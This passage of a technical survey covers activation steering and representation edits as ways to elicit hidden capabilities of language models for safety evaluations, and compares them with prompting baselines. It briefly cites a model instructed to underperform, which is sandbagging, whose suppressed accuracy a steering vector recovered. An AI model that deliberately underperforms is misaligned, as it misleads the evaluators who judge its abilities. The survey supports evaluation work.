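Mack says that learning vectors is now so fast that generating the steered answers takes most of the time. Trying 512 vectors on 32 questions requires 16,384 answers, which is manageable for short mathematics problems. Long cybersecurity tasks cost roughly $10 a run, according to AISI, so the same number of runs would cost about $164,000. An evaluator could test every vector on a few short tasks first and run only the best ones on the long tasks, but would then miss any vector that helps only on long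 tasks.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

A search can return hundreds of different vectors that all produce the same behaviour. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, began with an unsupervised vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer ordinary questions with computer code. They then trained new vectors to produce the same activations at layer 16, requiring each to be orthogonal to the original and to all the others. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be orthogonal to one another.

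The result weakens the case for making steering vectors orthogonal to get varied behaviours. If one behaviour can occupy more than 800 orthogonal directions, a search may keep finding it and miss another. So if several hundred vectors fail to reveal an ability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner offer two explanations but are not convinced by either. One is that the model stores common ideas such as code in several places so it can combine them with other ideas without interference. In support of this, they found fewer matching vectors for rarer behaviours, such as answering as an alien species. But they doubt the model would need 800 copies.

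The other explanation is that the new vectors push the model into states that it never enters by itself, and that these states happen to lead to code. The original vector had a length of 7, while the new ones were much longer. When the researchers shortened some of the new vectors to 7, the model stopped writing code. However, they had not penalised length during training, so shorter vectors that work may exist. The new vectors also worked on prompts outside their training set.

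The average of the first two new vectors sometimes produced code, but the averages of the first three and the first 20 did not. These averages may have failed because they were too short, rather than because the vectors lack a common meaning. The average of 20 orthogonal vectors of equal length is only about 22% as long as each of them, and the new vectors lost their effect when shortened.

Any kind of steering can push a model into unnatural states, but the risk is greater here because the search selects for large effects and has no examples of normal behaviour to keep it close to what the model usually does. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner propose having the model write code in the ordinary way and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations. An evaluator could test the arithmetic vector similarly by asking for step-by-step work and checking whether the activations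 shift along it. If they do, the vector probably reproduces something the model already does. If they don't, the vector may still reveal a real ability, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in use.

### Faster searches and small adapters

Some newer methods simplify the search further. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand use the Jacobian, a table of how much each number at the later layer changes when each number at the early layer changes slightly. They use it to calculate the directions in which a tiny vector has the largest effect. This takes roughly 15 runs of the model per pair of layers, so they can try every pair.

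They compared their vectors with those from Mack and Turner's method and with difference-in-means vectors on seven tests of risky tendencies in Qwen3-14B. Their method and Mack and Turner's, which both search for large changes, steered the model more strongly than the difference in means, and their effects transferred better between tests. Mack and Turner's method had a modest advantage when the model wrote full answers. However, these tests measure tendencies rather than abilities.

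Mack had earlier tried almost the same calculation on Qwen-1.8B, using only one prompt, and found that the first few directions had no interesting effect at any vector length. Mack's calculation used the objective's second derivatives at θ = 0. With p = 2 and q = 1, it gives the directions in which a tiny vector changes the later activations most. The two results therefore conflict, most likely because of the size of the model and the choice of prompts and layers.

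A search can also use small adapters in place of single vectors. Mack and Turner trained LoRA adapters at one early layer with the same objective. An adapter adds a different vector at each token, depending on that token's activation, so it could in principle reach behaviours that a fixed vector can't. The best adapter they report made Qwen-1.8B discuss the arithmetic problems in Portuguese. The model did so consistently, but it also confused multiplication with addition and made different errors on different problems. They concluded that their adapters generalised less coherently than their vectors.

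A later search on Qwen1.5-14B used small adapters at all 48 layers, trained to make the model's answers as different as possible from its usual ones. The training also rewarded confident predictions, to discourage gibberish. Of 20 training runs, five produced a behaviour that a single vector could largely reproduce. Three of these behaviours were clearly recognisable: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. These are styles of answering, so the results give little reason to expect this approach to uncover a hidden skill.

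Adapters may also differ less from vectors than they seem to. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) examined LoRA adapters trained on 17 tasks and nine behaviours across 18 models. Most of an adapter's gain came from one vector per weight matrix that was the same for every input. If that also holds for unsupervised adapters, their extra flexibility may add little. But the adapters in that study were trained on known tasks, and one vector for each of many matrices can still change a model in more ways than one vector at a single layer.

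## Training an edit of the model's representations

An evaluator who has the answers to some test problems can train an edit of the model's activations until the model solves more of them. The weights stay fixed, as in the methods described so far, but the edit is trained on the task itself. The evaluator usually doesn't need a condition in which the model already performs well. But this training may also teach the model something, as ordinary training does.

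### Representation fine-tuning

Representation fine-tuning, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in *ReFT* (2024), trains small edits of the activations at chosen layers and tokens. Their main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

If h has d numbers, R and W are tables with r rows and d columns, and b is a list of r numbers. The rank r is small. The rows of R have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they define r directions.

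- Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along those directions.
- Wh + b calculates new coordinates from the whole activation.
- The difference between the two is the change each coordinate needs.
- Rᵀ converts these r changes into a vector of d numbers, which the formula adds to h.

Suppose r is 1, with R = (0.6, 0.8), W = (1, 0) and b = 3. The activations (2, −1) and (6, 3) from the grafting example have coordinates 0.4 and 6 along R. Wh + b replaces these with 5 and 9, so the edited activations are (4.76, 2.68) and (7.8, 5.4). Setting W to zero would give both activations the same new coordinate, as grafting does, while setting W equal to R would add the same vector to both, as ordinary steering does. LoReFT includes both methods as special cases, and training finds the mixture that works best.

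The formula comes from a technique for finding which part of an activation represents an idea. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy the activation's coordinates along chosen directions from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as expected. Wu and colleagues also replace these coordinates, but their edit calculates the new values instead of copying them from another run.

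They edit only the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. Generated tokens feel the effect indirectly, because each layer's update draws on earlier tokens. To train the edit, they show the model prompts with correct outputs and adjust R, W and b to minimise

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yᵢ is token i of the correct output. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same formula but adjusts the weights.

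Each edit has 2rd + r adjustable numbers. At rank 4, which *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes as often sufficient, an edit to one layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28,676, eight times as many as a steering vector. Editing all 28 layers, with each layer's edit shared between tokens, would require 802,928. In their reasoning tests on LLaMA-7B, Wu and colleagues trained about two million numbers, or 0.031% of the model's size. The LoRA adapters they used for comparison had about 27 times as many.

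On eight tests of common sense with LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% and LoRA averaged 74.7%. LoRA did better on four arithmetic tests, averaging 46.9% to LoReFT's 42.6%. The gap was widest on GSM8K, where LoRA scored 37.5% and LoReFT 26.0%. Wu and colleagues suggest that editing the prompt's representations has less influence as the answer gets longer. If so, LoReFT suits short answers better than the long tasks that matter most in safety testing.

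These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023 and early 2024. They compare training methods with one another rather than with the untrained model, so they don't show how much of the skill the model already had. Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that the edits create new causal pathways in the model. *HEFT* (2025) lists two extensions of the method to new settings: FedReFT, for training spread across many devices, and CS-ReFT, for learning several skills without interference between them.

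### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to mark answers, not worked solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

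*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to train one steering vector per layer, with all the weights fixed. It compared the result with reinforcement learning on all the weights, using GSM8K and MATH for both training and testing. The last column of the table below is calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Vectors | All weights | Share of the full gain |
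|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 80% |
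| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |

The vectors recovered at least 80% of the gain in every case. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vectors sometimes did better than full training because having fewer numbers to adjust prevented overfitting. The researchers tried few training settings, however, so full training may have done better with others.

The starting scores are near zero partly because an answer counted only if the model put it inside a particular formatting command, which an untrained model often fails to do. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used different prompts, had another language model mark the answers, and always took the most probable next token. In their tests, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9% on GSM8K and the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.6%. This suggests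 that well over half of the 70-point gains on GSM8K came from format, prompting and sampling rather than mathematics. On MATH, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.3% in their tests, more than it scored after either kind of training in the table. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer test because it already scored 66% on GSM8K, and the vectors raised that score by 21 points.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested the method on six mathematics benchmarks in a follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% with the vectors and 43.8% after full training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 25.8% with the vectors and 26.4% after full training. Before this training, the Qwen model scored 14.3% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities and 24.8% when it always took the most probable token. Changing the sampling setting alone therefore produced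 about a third of the gain.

The researchers also trained vectors at single layers. In the Qwen model, a vector at layer 14 alone reached 40.0% accuracy. The vector at the last layer reached 29.4%, mainly by making the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt was enough to raise accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. The vectors at earlier layers did more than change the first word, and their effects are harder to explain. Two further vectors, trained at right angles to the originals at layers 14 and 15, did not match them, unlike the hundreds of interchangeable vectors that make a model write code.

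Sinii and colleagues conclude from the first study that the base models already had the reasoning skills, but this assumes that a steering vector can only amplify what a model contains, which an evaluator would want to check. Tests on material not used to train the vectors provide better support. Vectors trained on GSM8K's school problems raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to 48.7% on the harder MATH problems, compared with 40.8% for full training on GSM8K.

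Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Label-Free Steering*. They trained the vectors without correct answers. The model attempted each problem 32 to 64 times, and the training rewarded attempts that agreed with its most common answer. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 45.9% to 76.7%. Before training, the model's most common answer was already right on 73.4% of the problems, so the vectors mostly made it give that answer at the first attempt. This is strong evidence that the model already had the ability, but an evaluator could have found it by sampling repeatedly, without access to the model's internals.

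Vakada and colleagues trained and tested on the same 500 problems, as is usual for this kind of training. When they used the correct answers as rewards, accuracy with full training rose from 77.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy with the vectors stayed about the same, at 75.5%. Full training may have memorised some of the answers, since it adjusts 7.6 billion weights, which can store much more than the vectors' 100,352 numbers. The vectors also raised accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9% on 4,500 other MATH problems, a gain that memorised answers can't explain.

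The vectors learned some patterns from their training questions. On a test of reasoning about images, the trained model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people. On an audio test, one type of question about speech sounds made up 15.3% of the items but accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

It may seem surprising that so few numbers can change a model so much. Vakada and colleagues explain it with the gradient g, which lists how quickly the expected reward would rise if each adjustable number in the model changed. Training that may move only in certain directions can use only the part of g that lies along them, which they write as Pg. For a small enough step size η, they show that one step improves the expected reward by at least

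(η/2)‖Pg‖²

If g were (3, 0.1), training only the first number would give ‖Pg‖² = 9, and training only the second would give 0.01. So which numbers are trained can matter far more than how many. Training a single vector at each of nine layers in turn nearly always gave higher accuracy at the layers with a larger ‖Pg‖². On the 500 problems, the full set of vectors reached 76.7%, while a LoRA adapter with exactly as many numbers reached 69.3%.

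### Steering a base model with help from a reasoning model

Reasoning models are language models trained further to write long chains of thought before answering. Venhoff and colleagues asked whether this training gives a model new skills or teaches it when to use skills that its base model already has. They tested this by trying to reproduce the reasoning model's performance by steering the base model.

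1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes an activation as a mix of a few learned features, on the reasoning model's activations. It sorted the model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, with functions such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and found the tokens where the two models predicted different continuations. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. A small network learned how strongly to add it.
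3. To answer new questions, they ran both models on the same text. Where the two predicted the same next token, they used it. Where the predictions differed, they read the category from the reasoning model's activations and added the matching vector to the base model, which then produced the token.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, four with distillation, which trains a model to imitate text from a stronger one, and one, QwQ-32B, with both. Steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model in the reinforcement learning pairs. They report 11% for distilled models, but that average includes QwQ-32B, and the other four pairs average about 8%.

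The clearest comparison is between two reasoning models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, one by reinforcement learning and the other by distillation. On 500 MATH problems, steering raised the base model's score from 61% to 82% with guidance from the reinforcement-learning model, but only to 66% with guidance from the distilled one. The two reasoning models themselves scored about 96% and 98%. Steering also worked less well on harder problems. On the two MATH test sets, the 7B and 32B models in the reinforcement-learning group recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap, compared with the 76% average.

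In that group, the procedure steered about 5% to 12% of tokens. So few edits, drawn from so few vectors, could in principle carry the answers, though Venhoff and colleagues argue that they can't. If 6% of the tokens in a 500-token response are steered, the reasoning model makes 30 choices among up to 15 categories. Those choices can convey over 100 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. The vectors are unlikely to work as a code of this kind, but their small number doesn't rule it out.

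The procedure relies heavily on the reasoning model, whose text trains the vectors and the network that sets their strength, and whose activations determine where to steer and with which vector. For two of the pairs, the researchers replaced parts of the procedure with random choices. The full procedure recovered about 77% of the gap for both pairs, compared with 20% to 28% when the category was chosen at random. Random vectors of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

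Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use its existing skills, while distillation adds new ones. They accept that the low recovery for distilled models could instead be due to how they trained the vectors. Like the difference in means, the method needs a second model that already shows the ability, which limits its use to an evaluator.

### Vectors fitted to one example and edits that depend on the question

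Dunefsky and Cohan proposed training a single steering vector on a single prompt, using gradient descent to raise the probability of chosen output tokens. The training formula is the same as LoReFT's, but with only one example in the sum and one vector to adjust. The method resembles the unsupervised search, except that the researcher specifies the output.

A vector trained on one multiple-choice question can succeed just by favouring the letter of the right answer. Tan and colleagues, who calculate such vectors in a different way, found that a vector fitted to a single question generally does not transfer to other questions. In one exception, a vector fitted to a single labelled question raised accuracy from 4% to 59% in a model instructed to underperform.

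At the other extreme, some methods calculate a different edit for every question. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that takes a layer's activity at the end of the prompt as input and multiplies each of that layer's neurons by a number between 1 and 1.7. Neurons here are the intermediate values that a layer calculates before it updates the residual stream. They trained the network with reinforcement learning, using the correct answers to benchmark questions.

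On held-out questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this raised the scores of seven models by between 1.1 and 6.9 points. Qwen2.5-3B gained 6.9 points, compared with 1.4 from fixed multipliers in a pilot study. But much of the improvement depended on training with questions from the same benchmark. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, Qwen2.5-3B gained 4.8 points after training on that test's own questions and 0.1 after training on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-14B gained 5.1 and 3.2 points respectively. If the network had only helped the models use general knowledge they already had, the choice of training questions should have mattered less.

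### Where steering becomes ordinary training

The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they learn about the task, and gives the number of values each would set on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | What it learns from | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised vector | Prompts without answers | 3,584 |
| Difference in means | Examples with and without the behaviour | 3,584 |
| One-example vector | One chosen output | 3,584 |
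| One vector per layer, by reinforcement learning | Marks for attempts at hundreds or thousands of problems | 100,352 |
| Neuron multipliers | Correct answers to thousands of questions | Tens of millions |
| Category vectors | A reasoning model's text, and its activations during use | 17,920 to 53,760, plus a small network |
| LoReFT, rank 4, all layers | Complete correct outputs | 802,928 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Complete correct outputs | 10,092,544 |

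The two columns don't increase together. The neuron multipliers have more adjustable numbers than the LoRA adapter because the network that sets them needs about 4,100 for each neuron in a layer, even though it shares those numbers across layers. The category vectors have few numbers of their own but depend on a second model with billions.

Training a steering vector at every layer is close to fine-tuning. Many neural networks have bias terms, which are trainable constants that a layer adds to its output. A fixed steering vector is also a constant added to a layer's output, which is why Sinii and colleagues call their method "bias-only adaptation". Knowing whether an edit changes activations or weights therefore doesn't help much in judging whether it can teach the model something new.

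Whether the edit depends on the input matters more. Suppose two questions give the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the model answers A if the third number is positive and B if it is negative. A fixed vector changes the third number by the same amount for both questions, so it pushes the model towards the same answer each time. LoReFT with R = (0, 0, 1), W = (1, −1, 0) and b = 0 sets the third number to 1 for the first question and −1 for the second. The model then answers A to the first and B to the second, and both answers come from the edit. With more rows and layers, such an edit can store more answers or learn a new rule for producing them.

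The effect of a LoRA adapter, a small trained change to a model's weights, also depends on the input. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) analyses this effect as a constant shift plus corrections that depend on the input. On Llama 3.2 3B, the constant shift pointed in a similar direction to a separately fitted steering vector (cosine similarity 0.64).

A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, and it can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes produces by itself. A complete solution can contain facts and steps that the model would never have written. So if vectors trained on marks and a LoReFT edit trained on solutions give the same gain on new problems, the vectors' gain is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

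## Comparing steering with the best available prompts

Steering adds to what an evaluator knows about a model only if it brings out more than good prompting would. In most published comparisons, researchers tune the steering carefully but use a one-line prompt. Prompts still win many of these comparisons, and steering's clearest wins are in tests of style rather than ability.

### Setting a fair baseline

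A prompting baseline is the best score you can get by changing only the input text, within a stated search effort. A serious baseline uses at least four techniques.

- **Worked examples.** The researcher puts several solved problems before the test question, which show the model the expected method and format.
- **Step-by-step instructions.** The prompt asks the model to write out its working before it answers.
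- **Repeated sampling.** The model attempts each problem many times, and the researcher keeps the most common answer or, where a program can check success, any attempt that works. A prompt that succeeds on 5% of attempts at a hacking task has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20.
- **Automatic prompt search.** A program proposes prompts, scores them on validation problems, rewrites the best ones and repeats.

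Steering and prompting should get the same data and the same amount of tuning. If a researcher builds a vector from 100 labelled examples and tries 50 combinations of layer and strength, the prompt search should use the same 100 examples and try 50 candidate prompts. Both methods should also have the same scoring rule, token limit and number of attempts, and the final comparison should use held-out items.

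Testing on held-out items removes the luck in picking the best of many scores, but not the advantage of having searched. Suppose the true accuracies of the prompts a researcher might write are normally distributed, with a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 5 points. A single prompt then scores 45% on average, while the best of 50 scores about 56% and will keep that score on new questions. The invented numbers below show how this can create a false gap. Every row uses the same 200 held-out mathematics problems.

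| Condition (invented numbers) | Settings tried | Correct out of 200 | Steering's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 50 | 110 | |
| Question alone | 1 | 40 | 35 points |
| Question with a step-by-step instruction | 1 | 90 | 10 points |
| The same with four worked examples | 1 | 102 | 4 points |
| Best prompt from an automatic search | 50 | 112 | −1 point |

The vector leads the question alone by 35 points but has no lead over the searched prompt. A researcher who made only the first comparison might conclude that prompts miss the ability. With 200 questions, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so the last two rows are compatible with no difference.

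A weak prompting baseline always biases the comparison in steering's favour. A tuned vector's narrow win over a one-line prompt is therefore weak evidence for steering, though the result is convincing if the one-line prompt wins.

### Tests of style

Most direct comparisons test whether a model adopts a manner or brings up a topic. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) set the standard for such tests. It used 500 concepts for each of several layers in two Gemma 2 models and tested how well each method worked a concept into answers to ordinary questions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it was relevant to the question and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any rating gives a score of zero, which prevents a method from scoring well by repeating the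 concept in nonsense. *AxBench* used half of the questions to choose each vector's strength and the other half to score the vector at that strength.

In an early 2025 comparison, prompting beat every other method tested. The table gives scores at layer 20, including a later result from *Steer Like the LLM*.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
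| Representation fine-tuning, one direction | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Steering trained to imitate prompts (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Vectors taken from sparse autoencoders scored especially poorly on *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later found that these vectors perform almost as well as LoRA when researchers use labelled data to choose the features. But LoRA scored below prompting in the original tests, so this correction does not change the main result.

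The method in the table's last row does overturn it. *Steer Like the LLM* starts from answers that a model gave when a prompt successfully produced the desired trait. It then trains an edit at every layer to reproduce the activations the prompt caused, without the prompt. The edit adds a vector v to an activation h with the strength

α · max(0, ⟨w,h⟩ + b)

where training sets v, w and b. Some tokens therefore get a strong push and others none, as they do under a prompt. On three character traits, with the strength set so that answers were as coherent as prompted ones, this method scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 in three models, while prompting scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6.

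Two features of the experiment limit what these wins show about elicitation. The training data for the character traits are successful responses to a prompt, so prompting had already produced the behaviour. On AxBench, a stronger model wrote the edit's 72 training answers for each concept. The gain on the smaller Gemma model also came with noticeably less relevant answers.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) improved the difference in means by removing directions along which other concepts also vary. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting still scored higher than steering on AxBench (1.03 to 0.84). Steering scored higher on personality traits (82.4 to 70.4), emotions (89.4 to 76.7) and TruthfulQA (92.2 to 71.9), which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

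The steering was tuned separately for each concept, whereas the prompt was one short instruction. On TruthfulQA, this instruction lowered Gemma's score, which was 79.5 with no instruction. Simply choosing the better of these two prompts, the empty one, would have cut steering's lead from 20 points to 13. That lead is still large, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it a wider prompt search would remove.

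*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) describes the same 50-behaviour experiment as *What Can We Actually Steer?*. Bas and Novak built each vector from 200 examples and tried steering strengths from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompt was a single sentence telling the model who it was, followed by the question. Steering scored 71.3 and the prompt 69.4 on misaligned behaviours such as deception, and steering's lead on personality traits was just as narrow. The prompt scored 88.7 and steering 67.1 on stock characters such as pirates and vegan campaigners, and the prompt's lead was even larger for public figures. Because the prompt was so simple, these losses count heavily against steering.

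Steering beat prompting by more than 60 points at making the model invent facts. But the prompt told the model that it is someone who makes things up, which is an awkward way to ask for false statements, so the prompting baseline may have been weakest here. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering and about 80 under prompting. The steering average covers all trials, so excessive steering strength in some of them may explain part of the gap.

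*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares prompts with steering on four models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. Prompts worked well for positive sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering worked better for giving the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models have a habit of boxing their answers, which an instruction does not easily override. If they are right, prompts are weakest where training has pushed a model towards the opposite behaviour, which is also where evaluators most need an alternative.

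### Tests of ability

A style test has no right answer, so success on one doesn't show that steering can raise scores on tests of knowledge or skill. Instruction following lies between style and ability, because a program can check whether an answer has three sections or avoids commas, but these requirements concern form.

*Steer Like the LLM* tested 12 types of formatting instruction from IFEval, a benchmark of this kind. The steering column below gives results for the all-layer version that did best on average, which was trained to make the desired answers more probable. The last column gives results for a one-layer version combined with the written instruction.

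| Model | Prompt | Steering alone | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 69.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 68.7% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 71.9% | 93.1% |

Prompting was ahead in three of the four models, though another version of steering reached 69.2% on Mistral. Much of prompting's lead comes from five instruction types that include a detail such as the number of sections. The prompt includes that detail, but a single vector for "several sections" can't specify whether to write two or five. Without those five types, steering beat prompting in three of the four models.

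The last column is the best evidence here that steering can add something to a prompt. Combining the two raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points but lowered coherence by up to 6 points. However, the researchers trained the edits on examples of correct compliance, while the prompt only stated the instruction, so adding worked examples to the prompt might have produced some of the same gain.

Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, made the most direct comparison for mathematics and factual questions. They compared asking for step-by-step reasoning with adding a difference-in-means vector, which they built from about 300 questions, each asked once with a request to think step by step and once with a request to answer immediately.

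| Model and method | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | SAT maths | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt | 73.9% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, vector added once | 79.2% | 64.2% | 81.2% | 61.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, vector at every step | 78.3% | 64.5% | 80.5% | 62.7% | 71.5% |
| Mistral 7B, prompt | 50.7% | 49.0% | 60.8% | 40.0% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B, vector added once | 51.4% | 48.2% | 66.6% | 38.7% | 51.2% |
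| Mistral 7B, vector at every step | 48.2% | 52.3% | 62.7% | 42.3% | 51.4% |

The vectors lead by 1.1 to 1.7 points on average. Zhang and Viteri count wins on all four tests for Mistral, but only by taking the better of the two steering methods on each test. With either method fixed in advance, the vector wins on two or three tests.

They searched over layers and strengths for the vector but report no search over prompts. They also built the vector partly from 100 GSM8K training questions, which the prompt could have used as worked examples. Giving the prompt the same data and number of attempts might well have closed a gap of this size. Since the vector comes from activations recorded under a step-by-step prompt, the experiment could hardly have shown that prompts miss the ability.

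Studies of trained vectors suggest the same. Sinii and colleagues recovered most of one vector's gain by adding a single word to the prompt, and in Vakada and colleagues' experiment, taking the most common of many answers did almost as well as the trained vectors. None of these experiments compares a vector with a thoroughly searched prompt on a test of ability. Until someone makes that comparison, outperforming a simple instruction is weak evidence that steering elicits abilities that prompts miss in ordinary models.

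### When a prompt and a vector have the same effect

Prompts and vectors often produce similar behaviour, and Zhu and Zhu work out when they have exactly the same effect on one part of a model. That part is an attention head, which gathers information from the tokens already in the text. To update one token, the head gives every available token j a weight aⱼ and a value vⱼ, and outputs the weighted average

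o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(⟨q,kⱼ⟩/√d)

The query q comes from the token the head is updating, and the key kⱼ comes from token j. Each is a vector of d numbers. The head computes queries, keys and values by multiplying activations by three fixed weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V.

Adding a token to the prompt adds a term to each sum in the weighted average, while steering changes the weight and value of an existing token. For example, suppose values are single numbers, the last token of the question has weight 1 and value 2, and the tokens before it have a total weight of 4 and a value of 1 each. An added prompt token with weight 3 and value 6 makes the output (4 + 2 + 18)/8 = 3. Steering can produce the same output by giving the last token of the question a weight of 4 and a value of 5, since (4 + 20)/8 = 3. The steered token then contributes as much to each sum as the original last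 token and the added token together.

An exact match is always possible if the researcher can change the token's weight without changing its value. Zhu and Zhu state this sufficient condition as the existence of a shift z with

W_V z = 0 and ⟨W_Q h, W_K z⟩ ≠ 0

where h is the activation of the token that the head is updating. The first part means that z leaves the value alone, and the second that it changes the weight. If such a z exists, some steering vector gives exactly the same output as the added token. The condition is usually easy to meet, because W_V reduces an activation of thousands of numbers to a much shorter value, and many shifts disappear in the process.

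The same vector may not work for later tokens, because their queries differ. In the example, if a later token gives the prompt token a weight of 1 instead of 3, the combined token would need a value of 4, but the vector still gives it 5. The vector still matches the prompt if the change in the query is at right angles to two directions that depend on the prompt token and the vector. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries that match. Longer prompts and more steered tokens add more such directions. In tests on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, the errors grew with the distance from the matching set and generally with the number of tokens.

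The theorem applies only to one layer with the rest of the context held fixed, and the vector it constructs depends on the prompt, the question and the token being updated. Zhu and Zhu explicitly don't claim that prompting and steering are equivalent in the whole model or while it generates text freely.

The analysis did lead them to a useful change in practice. A prompt acts once, at the start, so they tried steering only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few, and then stopping. To replace steering of strength λ at a set S of positions by steering at a single position j, they derive the strength

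β = λ · Σᵢ aᵢ / aⱼ

where the sum runs over S. If 128 positions receive equal attention and λ is 0.1, β is 12.8. In their tests, this rule gave the closest match to the head's output among the strengths they tried. Across the four models, short interventions kept much of the effect on behaviour and usually did less damage to scores on MMLU-Pro and MATH. Those scores measure how much ability survived, and no one used this technique to raise them. Even so, an evaluator whose steered model becomes incoherent could reasonably try it.

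### The proof that steered states match no prompt

Mishra and colleagues consider the whole steered activation instead of one head's output. They prove, under four assumptions, that almost surely no prompt reproduces that activation.

- The functions inside the model are real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal their Taylor series. Common smooth functions such as GELU qualify, while functions with a sharp corner do not.
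- Training starts from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of steps.
- Activations are exact real numbers, with no rounding.
- For a difference-in-means vector, each of the two contrasting sets has at least two prompts. The prompts are not all of the same length, and no position holds the same token throughout a set.

Taken literally, the last assumption often fails, because chat models receive the same marker at the start of every prompt, though Mishra and colleagues believe it holds for all practical sets. But the assumption matters only for constructing an example in the proof, and a different example could probably avoid it.

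Write r̃ᵢ for the steered activation at token i of one prompt and r′ₖ for the ordinary activation at token k of another. The main theorem states that

P(r̃ᵢ = r′ₖ) = 0

where the probability is over the random initial weights. Versions of it cover random vectors and difference-in-means vectors. A third version covers a vector that someone has chosen specifically to make two activations equal. That vector succeeds at one token, but the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

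The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. One choice of weights with a nonzero distance is therefore enough to rule out the first possibility, and the proof constructs one for each case.

A toy model with one weight w shows how this works. Suppose prompts A, B and C give the activations w, w² and w³, and the steering vector is C's activation minus B's, or w³ − w². Steering A gives w + w³ − w². This equals B's activation only if

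w³ − 2w² + w = w(w − 1)² = 0

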